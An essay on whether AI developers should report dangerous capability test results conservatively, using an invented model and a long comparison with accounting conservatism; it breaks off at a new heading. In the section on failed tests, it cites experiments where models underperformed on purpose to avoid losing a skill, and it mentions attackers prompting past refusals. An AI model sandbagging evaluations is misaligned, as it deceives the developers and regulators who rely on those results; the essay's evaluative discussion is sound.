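# Should AI developers report dangerous capability results conservatively?

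## How dangerous capability results are produced and where caution can enter

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Several of the companies that build the most capable models run these tests before releasing a model, then publish the results and their judgement about whether it is safe to release. They often have to describe unclear evidence. A model may do well on some tasks and badly on others, the experts who try it may disagree, and its score may fall close to the level that the company had said would concern it.

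Caution can enter a dangerous capability result at several points between running the test and publishing the report. Opinions differ about the last point, where the developer states the result, and whether that statement should deliberately lean toward the more dangerous reading. Those who favour conservative reporting think a developer should need less evidence to report a danger than to report its absence, much as accountants have long recognised losses on weaker evidence than gains. Others favour neutral reporting, in which the developer gives its best estimate and the uncertainty around it, and keeps any extra caution out of the figure. More suspicious critics point out that a warning about a model's power also advertises the model.

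The public learns of the results through a small set of documents. A safety policy states which abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, released with a model, gives the model's test results and the developer's safety judgement based on them. A periodic risk report sets out the developer's case for how much catastrophic risk its models pose with safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it, the board and an oversight trust receive it, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted text.

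Regulators read these documents to check whether a developer has followed its policy. Business customers want to know what the model will refuse to do, investors look for potential products and liabilities, and rival developers compare the documents with their own. The public mostly sees a single sentence quoted by a journalist.

AI developers vary widely in how much they publish about dangerous capability tests. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared seven developers in 2025, it counted 36 pages on severe-risk tests from Anthropic, 16 from OpenAI, eight from Google DeepMind and one, without numbers, from Meta. It found no reported tests of this kind from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Anthropic's practice is the easiest to follow because it publishes the most, but it may not be typical.

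### From the test to the sentence

The developer of Larch, an invented model, wants to know whether the model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks tasks that stand in for parts of the job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of such a set, which includes long virology planning exercises, virology questions with images, a test of whether the model can design DNA that evades commercial screening, and sessions in which biologists and chemists probe the model for help with an attack. Larch's developer chooses 120 troubleshooting problems from virology laboratories.

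The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. The developer takes a version of Larch that does not refuse dangerous requests, gives it software tools and web search, and tries different instructions. Larch solves 89 of the 120 problems, a score of 0.74 with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.82. The interval accounts only for chance in which problems ended up on the test.

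Readers need a comparison to interpret a score. Suppose that virologists average 0.60 on the same problems, and that the developer decided beforehand to treat any score above 0.80 as a warning sign. Larch's score would then be above the expert average but below the warning threshold, and the developer could put either comparison first. Real cards use both kinds. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on its planning exercises as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the image questions, the model scored 0.58, more than double the expert average of 0.221 used for comparison.

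A capability threshold, unlike any of these lines, is a level of ability, named in advance in the safety policy, that calls for stronger safeguards or further action once a model reaches it. The policy states it in words. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use them, which doesn't translate into a particular score. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the next model in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the next biology threshold but complained that readers need to know what higher number would have triggered it.

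Anthropic asks specialists to rate uplift, which is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with other available resources. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0, so whoever wrote up the results had to summarize differing judgments in prose.

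### What a failed test proves

Larch's 89 successes and 31 failures are different kinds of evidence. A success shows that the model can solve the problem, but a failure may be the tester's fault. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a test can establish the least a model is able to do, but not the most. Its example, now old, is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a benchmark of software flaws. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and working procedure around it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

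The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a test draws out of a model and what a more skilled or better funded user could draw out. It has many causes. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, reports that trivial changes to a question's layout can change scores substantially. The model may also refuse to answer. Anthropic noticed that even the version without safeguards occasionally declined or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Models may also underperform on purpose. CeSIA cites experiments in which several models did arithmetic badly when they believed a high score would lead their developer to remove the skill.

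A test may also understate a model's capability because the tester gives the model too few resources. On a task of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave human participants two to three hours, and the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and urged the company to raise the model's limits or justify them.

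Larch's interval doesn't account for any of this. If a determined group with better tools could get 0.85 from Larch, the figure that matters would be outside the interval of 0.66 to 0.82, even though the developer calculated the interval correctly.

A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. A rule-out is a judgement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, based on its failure at tasks the ability would require. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets two conditions for a rule-out. The task must be a prerequisite, so that a model that can't do it very likely lacks the ability. The model must also fail robustly, even after the kind of effort that a malicious person with full access to it might make, which could include training it on harmful tasks. Larch solves three-quarters of its problems, so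 its developer can't base a rule-out on that result. The developer would have to find a harder step that every weapon-maker must complete, and show that Larch robustly fails at it.

In practice, a model's failures are often less clear-cut. Anthropic argued that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon because the model's ideas were weak, its strategic judgement was poor, and it made mistakes that took expertise to catch. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with the conclusion but raised concerns about the evidence, because perhaps fewer than ten experts had supplied the ratings and Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check.

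Successes can mislead too, because a test problem may have little in common with what a weapon-maker would face. Anthropic distrusts its own DNA-screening test on these grounds, because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some valid ones. Weak elicitation produces misses, in which a developer fails to report a real danger, while tasks that are easier than the real thing produce false alarms, in which it reports a danger that doesn't exist. A developer who corrects only for misses will bias its results toward false alarms.

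### Where caution gets in

Caution can enter Larch's result at the measurement, the threshold, the classification and the wording.

The result depends first on how Larch is tested. In the form customers will get, with refusals and filters in place, it solves 49 of the 120 problems, a score of 0.41. Without safeguards but with plain instructions and no tools, it solves 74, or 0.62. It scores 0.74 only when testers make the full effort. A reader who sees only the 0.41 will think Larch is poor at virology, when it is fairly good at it but often refuses to answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required tests on models without safety mechanisms, because an attacker might use prompts to get past a model's refusals or might steal the model. It also required testers to consider the resources a realistic attacker would have.

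The 0.41 is still worth reporting. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should report results from both before and after safeguards, and gave a small demonstration. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each got 70–75% on a set of chemistry questions that measure potentially dangerous knowledge. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only the knowledge scores would have hidden this difference, while reporting only the compliance rates would have made o1 look similar to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew far less chemistry.

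The two conditions can even be separate products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos.

Testing hard mostly corrects an existing bias toward scores that are too low. The result could be too high if the testers used help that no attacker could get, or if the developer added an allowance for future improvements and published the sum. The 2025 policy did include a margin for what others might do with a model in the months after testing. For Larch, an allowance of 0.05 won't mislead readers as long as the card lists it separately from the measured 0.74. If the card listed only 0.79, readers would mistake the allowance for part of the measurement.

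Caution can also enter through the threshold. Suppose the developer becomes concerned at a score of about 0.90 but sets the threshold at 0.80 to leave itself time to prepare. The difference of 0.10 is a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the developer's best estimate and the figure it acts on. METR recommends something similar in its template, where the benchmark scores that trigger closer testing are well below the performance of human experts. A reader who knows only that the threshold is 0.80 will take a score of 0.81 as a sign of danger, when the developer meant it as a signal to start preparing.

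Then the developer classifies the model. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that this might go on for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. Precautionary classification means treating a model as over a threshold because the developer cannot show that it is under. Other rules are possible, and the table gives Larch's label under three of them, with the threshold at three different positions. Larch's score is 0.74 in every case, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.82.

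| Line | Over, unless the whole interval is under | Best estimate decides | Under, unless the whole interval is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | over | over | under |
| 0.80 | over | under | under |
| 0.90 | under | under | under |

At the developer's own threshold of 0.80, the label depends entirely on which rule is used. The margins also add up, so under the precautionary rule Larch counts as "over" even though its best estimate is 0.16 below the score at which the developer expects real danger. A reader who sees only the word "over" can't tell whether the best estimate is 0.16 below that score or 0.16 above it.

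The last step is wording the result. Once the developer has chosen the precautionary label, it could explain in the card that Larch scored 0.74 against a line of 0.80, probably falls short, and gets the stronger safeguards because the developer can't rule out that it is over the line. It could instead write that Larch may be over, or simply that Larch is over. A developer inclined to play down the risk could truthfully write that it found no conclusive evidence of the ability, which would reassure most readers. Drafts can easily shift between these versions. In the summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic judges that the model can help with known weapons. It later calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence, and concludes from the test scores that the model "may cross" the threshold.

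### Testing hard, acting cautiously and reporting with a lean

Thorough testing improves the evidence, and its main drawback is the expense. Acting cautiously means weighing the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a developer, allowing for whatever its testers missed, estimates a one in five chance that its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Stronger safeguards are then worth adding if the harm they would prevent, should the model be over the threshold, is more than five times their cost. For biological weapons, it very probably is. Adding the safeguards doesn't change the estimate that the model is over the threshold, so the developer can still report it as one in five.

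Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but still gave the model wider biology restrictions than weaker models get. Filters that stop attackers also stop some legitimate biologists, but a developer can adjust them without making any new claim about what the model can do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut the biology blocks on an earlier model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

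Precautionary classification blurs the distinction because a rule about how to act is published as a label. When someone shortens the text for a summary or a headline, they cut the words "act as though" first, and what remains reads as a finding. A developer reporting conservatively would make that cut deliberately. If it thought there was a one-in-five chance that Larch had reached the threshold, it might write that Larch has reached it, while a neutral report would give the probability.

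## How accounting uses conservatism and why it is disputed

Accountants had to choose between conservative and neutral reports long before AI developers did. Their traditional rule was to anticipate no profits but all losses. A merchant who expected to sell his wool at a gain recorded the gain only after the sale, but if the market price fell below what he had paid, he wrote the stock down at once. *Conservatism Research* (Basu, 2009) traces this practice to medieval business records, including a loss entered in 1406 because a price had fallen. French law required the practice for inventories from 1673. An English court held in 1906 that a balance sheet should show that a company's position is "at least as good as there stated", but need not show that it is no better.

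The traditional adage about conservatism in accounting is "anticipate no profit, but anticipate all losses". Taken literally, it would require firms to record losses on the basis of a rumour. Watts (2003), in *Conservatism in accounting part I*, treats it as the extreme form of a milder principle, that profits need more verification than losses before they enter the accounts. Most researchers now use the definition from Basu (1997), in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings*, which says that accountants demand more verification of good news than of bad, so earnings reflect bad news sooner. An accountant who follows this principle applies different standards of evidence to gains and losses, but needn't think the loss more likely than the gain or exaggerate its size.

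### Two lawsuits

A furniture maker is defending one lawsuit and bringing another, each for $10 million. Its lawyers think it has a 60% chance of having to pay in the first case and a 60% chance of collecting in the second. The expected loss and expected gain are both $6 million, so they cancel out. But IAS 37, the international accounting standard for such cases, sets different thresholds for recording losses and gains. According to the IFRS Foundation's *Prudence* (2014), a staff paper for the international standard setter, a firm records a loss when it will probably have to pay, but records a gain only when it is virtually certain to collect. "Probably" means more likely than not. For a single claim, the firm normally records the most likely outcome, so the furniture maker records a $10 million loss and no gain.

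The table shows what happens to the two claims as the odds change. The standard does not define "virtually certain" as a percentage, but 98% is high enough under any interpretation.

| Chance of payment | Suit the firm may lose | Suit the firm may win |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | no mention | no mention |
| 40% | described in the notes | no mention |
| 60% | $10 million loss | described in the notes |
| 98% | $10 million loss | $10 million gain |

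ACCA's *Conceptual Framework*, a guide from an accountancy body, points out that the two sides in a court case can account for the same likely payment differently. The unequal treatment also distorts comparisons between years. If the furniture maker loses the first case next year and wins the second, next year's accounts show only the $10 million gain, because it has already booked the loss. Its profits look bad one year and good the next, although its overall legal position was even throughout.

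The legal claim that the firm expects to win is still disclosed in the notes to its accounts. The rule determines which facts affect the profit figure and which appear only in the notes, and most of the information is disclosed in one place or the other. The rule is also less severe than it sounds, because a loss with a one-in-five chance appears only in the notes. If the developer of Larch, the invented model of the previous section, followed IAS 37, the body of its system card would describe a one-in-five chance that the model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but the summary would not classify the model as "over". Precautionary classification is much more conservative than this accounting rule.

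### Reacting to news and valuing low from the start

Suppose a drug company buys a patent for $30 million. If a trial goes badly and the patent's value falls to $10 million, the company writes off $20 million. If the trial goes well and the value rises to $50 million, the company keeps the patent on its books at $30 million and records the gain only as sales come in. Accounting researchers call this conditional conservatism because the treatment depends on whether the news is good or bad.

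A rival spends $30 million on its own laboratory instead. US rules generally make it deduct the whole amount from profit immediately, however promising the research. This is unconditional conservatism, in which the firm sets a low value before any news arrives. If the rival's trial fails, it has no research asset left to write down, so its balance sheet shows no sign of the failure. In *Econometrics of the Basu Asymmetric Timeliness Coefficient and Accounting Conservatism*, Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev (2013) treat this as the key difference between conditional and unconditional conservatism, since only the conditional kind carries new information. The unconditional kind can even mislead, because a company that cuts its research budget will report a jump in profit. Stephen Penman and Xiao-Jun Zhang have studied whether investors recognize the reason for such jumps.

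Basu suspects that people misunderstood each other for decades because they confused conditional and unconditional conservatism. The chief complaint against conservatism, that overstating expenses now means overstating income later, applies most directly to the unconditional kind. He also quotes a 1941 defence by Wilcox and Hassler, who argued that the unequal treatment is consistent. They wrote that in business "assets tend to escape and liabilities tend to adhere", so a doubtful debt is more likely than a doubtful asset to turn out real. But this is an argument about probabilities, and a neutral accountant could accept it by using better probabilities in the estimate.

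A developer could be conservative in either way. It might add 0.05 to every score or routinely put every new model over the threshold, which would resemble valuing the laboratory at nothing from its first day. Or it might report an alarming test result after one run but a reassuring one only after three. Readers could learn something from a change in reports made the second way, but they would learn little about a particular model from a routine "over".

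### Basu's regression

To find out whether accountants really behave this way, Basu needed a measure of news that didn't come from the accounts. He used share prices. Investors react to good and bad news about a company as it arrives, without waiting for an auditor, so the year's return on a share gives a rough measure of what happened to the firm. His regression asks how much of that reaches the same year's earnings:

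X / P = a₀ + a₁D + b₀R + b₁(D × R) + error

X is earnings per share, P is the share price at the start of the year, and R is the year's return on the share. D equals 1 if the return is negative and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b₀ is the slope for good news, or how much earnings rise for each extra unit of return. The slope for bad news is b₀ + b₁. If accountants treated all news alike, b₁ would be zero and one straight line would fit all the data. Conservatism should make the line steeper where returns are negative.

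Basu reports in his abstract that earnings were two to six times as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones. *Asymmetric Timeliness in Earnings* (Jackson, Shan and Taylor, 2020) gives his main estimates as 0.059 for b₀ and 0.216 for b₁, which makes the bad-news slope 0.275. For a firm worth $100 million, a 20% rise in the share price goes with about $1.2 million of extra earnings that year. A 20% fall goes with earnings about $5.5 million lower, leaving aside the small shift that a₁ adds. The whole regression explained only about a tenth of the variation in earnings.

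Jackson and colleagues repeated the exercise on 216,536 yearly observations of US firms from 1970 to 2019. The extra slope for bad news grew in every decade, from 0.094 in the 1970s to 0.375 in the 2010s. The slope for good news shrank and, across all firms, turned slightly negative. They attribute this to the growing number of companies that report losses while their shares rise, often because they invest heavily in software, research and other things that accountants deduct from profit immediately. They also split earnings into parts that move with the market, with the industry and with the firm alone, and found nearly all of the asymmetry in the firm-specific part. Outsiders find that part hardest to check, so a rule about verification ought to matter most there.

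### Conservatism in data that has none

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the regression can produce signs of conservatism from artificial data that contains none. Panos Patatoukas and Jacob Thomas showed the same problem in real data by replacing this year's earnings with last year's. Last year's earnings couldn't reflect this year's news, so the bend should have disappeared, but it remained. Patatoukas and Thomas advised researchers to stop using the measure and to draw no conclusions from earlier work that relied on it.

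Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev thought this alarmist. In their *Econometrics* paper, they divide the news in a share price into news that accountants always record immediately, news that they record immediately only if it is bad, and news that they always record late, such as the value of future growth. They showed algebraically that, other things being equal, the bend appears only when the second kind of news is present.

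*On Estimating Conditional Conservatism* (2013), a companion paper by Ball and colleagues, examines the last condition. Firms differ in the earnings and returns that investors already expect of them. If firms with habitually poor earnings are overrepresented among those whose shares fell, the pooled data will pair low earnings with bad returns even when the accounts don't reflect the year's news. That would explain why last year's earnings show the same bend. Patatoukas and Thomas had blamed differences in share price, but the false bend remained when Ball and colleagues sorted firms into groups with nearly identical prices. It became insignificant once they compared each firm with its own average. The bend in current earnings was smaller after the same correction, but it remained.

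Dutta and Patatoukas (2017), in *Identifying Conditional Conservatism in Financial Accounting Data*, built a model in which Basu's coefficient is positive even without conservatism and varies with factors unrelated to accounting, such as how lopsided share returns are. They then tested for conservatism using accruals, the adjustments accountants make to turn cash flows into profits. Conservative accountants should make larger and more erratic accruals in response to bad news. They found this pattern, mainly due to write-downs of inventory, long-lived assets and goodwill (the premium a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets).

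Critics of Basu's regression have also found conservatism using a different method, and anyone can read the write-down rules that produce it. The size of the effect is much less certain. The rise that Jackson and colleagues found should also be treated with some caution, because their main results use Basu's original regression. However, another of his tests, which compares one year's change in earnings with the next, gave similar results.

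### Why firms lean toward bad news

If conservatism were merely a bad habit, it should have died out. Watts offered four reasons for its survival: contracts, litigation, tax and regulation.

The argument from contracts is that conservative accounts protect lenders. A bank that lends a firm $50 million gets back at most that sum plus interest, but could lose most of it if the firm fails. Loan contracts therefore contain covenants, which are conditions such as keeping net assets above $80 million. A firm that books its losses early will breach the covenant early, while the bank can still recover some of its money. Conservative accounts also stop managers from collecting bonuses, or shareholders from taking dividends, out of profits that never arrive. *Debt Contract Enforcement and Conservatism* gives some causal support for the argument. When a legal change made it easier to enforce debts,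 borrowing firms recognised losses sooner, and the effect was largest among those that had increased their borrowing.

Litigation also encourages conservatism, because shareholders sue over inflated accounts far more often than over understated ones. Heflin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Post-litigation reporting conservatism*, compared US firms facing shareholder suits with firms at similar risk of one. After a suit, the defendants' accounts became more conservative and stayed so for up to three years. Other clients of the same audit office also became more conservative, although nobody had sued them. But the paper also cites work by Manchiraju and co-authors, who found that firms on average became more conservative after legal changes reduced the threat of suits, which fear of litigation alone does not easily explain.

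Taxes give a firm a reason to postpone profit whether or not anything bad has happened, so they mostly encourage unconditional conservatism. Regulators are held responsible when a company collapses after overstating its profits, but rarely when a company has understated them. Watts's follow-up, *Conservatism in Accounting Part II*, surveyed tests of the four explanations and concluded that all of them matter.

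The type of conservatism seems to affect whether it protects a firm from litigation. *Conservative Reporting and Securities Class Action Lawsuits* links conditional conservatism to fewer suits, more dismissals and smaller penalties, but finds no such link for two measures of unconditional conservatism. These are associations, and they may arise because careful managers both report conservatively and do fewer things that lead to lawsuits.

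People whom a misused AI model might harm are in roughly the lender's position. They have a lot to lose if a report is too reassuring and little to gain if the model turns out better than expected. But unlike the lender and the borrower, the readers of a system card have not agreed in advance on what will follow a bad report.

### When early warnings make contracts worse

Even for lenders the argument isn't settled, because a healthy firm that breaches a covenant costs both sides money. In an invented example, 20 of 100 borrowers are failing. Neutral accounts trigger alarms for 16 of the failing firms and 8 of the healthy ones, while conservative accounts trigger them for 19 failing firms and 24 healthy ones. Conservatism makes clean reports more reliable, since only one of the 57 firms with clean reports is failing, compared with four of 76 under neutral accounting. But it also lowers the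 share of alarms that are correct from two-thirds to 44%.

If the lender calls in the loan after every alarm, the conservative accounts prevent three misses but cause 16 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 5.3 times as much as a false alarm.

Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues modeled this formally in *Accounting Conservatism and the Efficiency of Debt Contracts* (2009). In their model, lenders and borrowers know how conservative the accounts are and set the covenants and interest rate to match. Conservatism still made the contracts less efficient, contrary to what Watts had suggested and many empirical researchers had assumed. The result depends on what the lender can observe. If a borrower can switch to riskier projects after getting the loan, and the lender can't verify the switch, the benefits of conservative accounts may outweigh the harm from their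 false alarms.

What I find hard to get around in this objection is that it grants the lender's lopsided losses and still comes out against conservatism.

Lenders have reason to act on weaker evidence because they are more exposed to failure. They can do so by writing stricter loan covenants, even when the accounts are neutral.

### Prudence leaves the framework and comes back

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies follow in most large economies outside the United States. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the US rules. Each board uses a conceptual framework, a statement of what financial information is for, as a guide when it writes standards.

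The older international framework required both neutrality and prudence. Accounts had to be free from bias, but preparers also had to be cautious in their estimates, so that they did not overstate assets and income or understate liabilities and expenses. They could not take this caution so far as to create hidden reserves. In 2010 the IASB and the FASB agreed on new wording that left out prudence. They reasoned that a duty to be prudent would produce bias even with the ban on deliberate misstatement, and that understating assets in one period often inflates reported performance in a later one.

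Many people wanted prudence back. The 2014 staff paper lists their reasons: managers are optimists by nature, investors worry more about losses than about missed gains, and the financial crisis had shown the harm careless estimates could do. Opponents replied that investors already allow for managers' optimism, and that it is the job of investors and regulators to be cautious when they analyse a company. They also complained that nobody agreed on what prudence meant, and the responses did contain eight different interpretations.

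The IASB dealt with this by distinguishing two kinds of prudence, which the IFRS Foundation's *Asymmetry in treating gains and losses* (2016) explains. Cautious prudence means taking equal care over gains and losses under uncertainty. Asymmetric prudence means recognising losses earlier than gains, for instance by requiring less persuasive evidence for losses. The board accepted cautious prudence because it can offset managers' optimism and bring the accounts back to neutral, but refused to make asymmetric prudence a general requirement.

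Under the final 2018 text, quoted in Disclosure Hub's *The IASB's conceptual framework* (2018), prudence supports neutrality and does not allow a firm to understate or overstate its assets. Prudence also does not imply "a systematic need for more persuasive evidence" for gains than for losses. Individual standards may still treat the two differently where that gives readers more useful information, so the rule for the furniture maker's lawsuits survived. While the wording was still a draft, *Never Ending Story* (2015), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), objected that the board was "defining away a conflict", because many people regard the asymmetry between gains and losses as the essence of prudence.

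The FASB did not follow. Its 1980 framework included prudence, though it warned that conservatism tends to conflict with neutrality. Its current framework omits prudence as inconsistent with neutrality. Yet American standards still require firms to write down goodwill and other long-lived assets that have lost value, and forbid writing them up. Heflin and colleagues found that even after the FASB dropped the principle in 2010, firms still became more conservative after lawsuits. This evidence largely supports Watts's 2003 prediction that attempts to ban conservatism would fail.

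In the IASB's terms, Larch's developer would be using cautious prudence if it raised the estimate to allow for the elicitation gap, because the aim would still be an accurate figure. Writing "over" when the corrected estimate gives a one-in-five chance of that would be asymmetric prudence. An argument for making the correction doesn't justify writing "over", though the two steps are easy to confuse when both push the result in the same direction.

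### Saving profit for a bad year

The ban on hidden reserves addressed an old trick for making bad years look good. Suppose a bank earns $200 million a year before bad loans. It loses $50 million to bad loans in each of three good years and $110 million in a poor fourth year, so its true profits are $150 million in each good year and $90 million in the fourth. If it sets aside $70 million in each good year, and calls this prudent, it reports profits of $130 million in those years and builds up a surplus of $60 million. In the fourth year it uses the surplus, charges only $50 million for bad loans, and reports a profit of $150 million, which makes its worst year look like its best.

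In September 1998 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, attacked such "cookie jar reserves" in a speech. That November SunTrust, a large bank in Atlanta, agreed to restate its earnings for 1994 to 1996 and to cut its reserve for bad loans by $100 million, after SEC staff had questioned the reserve during a merger review. The case alarmed bank supervisors, who welcomed large reserves because they wanted banks to be able to survive a recession. The SEC wanted the same reserve figure to give investors an accurate picture of each year's profit.

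The rules of the time favoured the SEC. Banks used an incurred-loss model, under which they could book a loss only once they had evidence, such as a missed payment, that it had probably already happened. This made it harder to hide profit in the reserve, but in 2008 it also made banks book losses late, when many people already expected them. Supervisors and governments pressed for a change.

Under the expected-loss rules that replaced it, a bank records expected losses before a borrower misses a payment. If a $1 million loan has a 2% chance of default over the next year, and the bank would lose half the money in a default, it records a $10,000 loss on the day it makes the loan. The international version, in force since 2018, initially counts losses from defaults expected within a year, then counts them over the whole life of the loan if the borrower's credit worsens significantly. The American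 version, which large listed banks adopted from 2020, covers the whole life of the loan from the start.

These rules make banks record losses earlier than the old ones did, so they look more conservative. But the international standard requires an unbiased, probability-weighted estimate, and banks may not add a safety margin to it. Insurance accounts do allow for uncertainty, but as a separate item. Some asymmetry arguably remains in the bank rules, because lenders charge interest to cover expected defaults but must record the expected losses before receiving most of that interest. Still, much of the improvement came from letting banks report a probability before they had proof. A developer who estimates a one-in-five chance that a model has a dangerous capability can do the same without biasing the estimate.

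A developer can build up something like a hidden reserve. If Larch's card already labels it as over the threshold because there is a one-in-five chance that it is, a successor that really is over will get the same label, and readers won't see that anything has changed. The bank's reported profits add up to the true total after four years because borrowers eventually repay or default, but no similar process corrects an exaggerated capability label.

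### Conservatism in words

Most of a system card is prose, so the closest parallel in accounting is the text that companies file alongside their figures. *Narrative Conservatism* (García Lara, García Osma and Zhu, 2021) studies form 8-K, which US companies must file within days of an important event. It examines whether companies report bad news faster than good news, explain it more fully, and use a tone that reflects it more closely.

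The study treated a day as having news if a company's share price rose or fell by at least three times its average daily change in that direction, and matched each filing to the nearest such day. It measured tone as the number of positive words minus negative words per thousand words, and treated phrases like "did not increase" as negative. It used the length of the text and the number of exhibits and graphs as proxies for completeness. The sample covered 6,477 firms from 1993 to 2020.

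The text was conservative on all three measures. Firms filed sooner and wrote more after bad news, and they changed their tone more for a fall in the share price than for an equal rise. The pattern was stronger in voluntary filings and in firms whose earnings showed less conditional conservatism, so some companies may report in words the bad news that they leave out of their figures. But the difference in tone and length appeared only from around the financial crisis.

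Other researchers have found managers doing the opposite. García Lara and colleagues cite evidence that firms release bad news after trading hours and at the end of the week, when fewer investors are watching, and that some disclose less after a lawsuit. The findings are partly compatible, because a study that identifies bad news by a fall in the share price misses bad news that a firm has kept from the market, and because longer disclosures may contain more padding.

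Accounting researchers can compare a company's statements and figures with its share price, which the company doesn't set. A model's dangerous capabilities have no market price, so outsiders who want to know whether a system card overstates or understates them usually have to start from the developer's own test results.

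## The case for reporting the more dangerous reading

The simplest defence of conservative reporting is that overlooking a dangerous ability could do more harm than warning of one the model lacks. Someone might use an overlooked ability to start an epidemic, whereas a false warning leaves customers with filters they didn't need. This argument doesn't require the dangerous reading of a result to be the more likely one.

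### Acting on a 2% chance

Suppose that a company which offers Larch to its own customers has to decide whether to add a biology filter, and that the filter would work. If Larch is harmless, the filter brings a loss F, mostly from the legitimate work that it blocks. If Larch is dangerous and the company has no filter, the loss is M, meaning the harm minus what the filter would have cost. Write p for the probability that Larch is dangerous. The expected loss is pM without the filter and (1 − p)F with it, so the company should add the filter when

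pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should act once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. For example, if 1,000 models each have a 3% chance of being dangerous, filtering them all wastes 970 filters, while filtering none lets 30 dangerous models through, which does as much harm as 1,500 wasted filters. If the chance is 1%, filtering them all is worse, because it wastes 990 filters to prevent harm equal to 500. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and the threshold would be about 17% with a ratio of 5 and about 0.1% with a ratio of 1,000.

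A reader who knows the probability can apply this rule even if the report doesn't favor the more dangerous reading. A defender who argues from "act at 2%" to "report danger at 2%" therefore needs a further premise about readers, such as that they see only a label, or that they treat the lack of a warning as a finding that the model is safe.

How much it helps to report the more dangerous reading depends on what readers see and how they interpret silence. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 60 have a 1% chance of being dangerous, 30 have a 10% chance and 10 have a 70% chance. The table gives the expected results for a reader for whom a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, with the harm from one false alarm as the unit.

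| What developers publish, and how the reader takes it | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning above 50%; the reader takes silence for safety | 3.6 | 3 | 183 |
| A warning above 50%; the reader knows the rule | 0 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| A warning above 2% | 0.6 | 30 | 60 |
| The probability itself | 0.6 | 30 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold for a warning from a 50% chance of danger to 2% cuts the loss from 183 to 60 for a reader who assumes that models without a warning are safe. A reader who knows about the 50% threshold will work out that the 90 models without a warning have an average 4% chance of being dangerous, and will filter every model. The lower threshold still helps that reader, though much less, and it doesn't help a reader who is given the probabilities.

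Accounting theorists attach a similar condition to their version of the argument. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Managers’ Ability to Gather Information Can Affect the Value* (2020) explains that the best degree of conservatism for shareholders balances the expected costs of false positives and false negatives when the accounting system is the only source of information. Someone who reads one sentence about Larch in a newspaper is in roughly that position, but the developer has every transcript, and a regulator may be able to ask for them.

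Readers also differ in what they stand to lose. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm for another reader, that reader should filter just the 10 riskiest models, for a loss of 21. If warnings start at 2%, the same reader would filter 40 models, for a loss of 33. With a single label, the developer has to choose one reader's weighting of misses against false alarms and impose it on everyone else.

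Another difficulty is that, when the stakes are very high, nearly every capable model would carry the same routine warning. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that a safety claim needs stronger evidence the more severe and irreversible the possible failure. Aviation regulators use a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie adopts their principle but not a number, because AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate one. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, Larch's developer would have to warn of danger unless it could put the chance below 0.1%, which would be hard to do with 120 test problems and a handful of experts.

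### Deciding that an ability is absent

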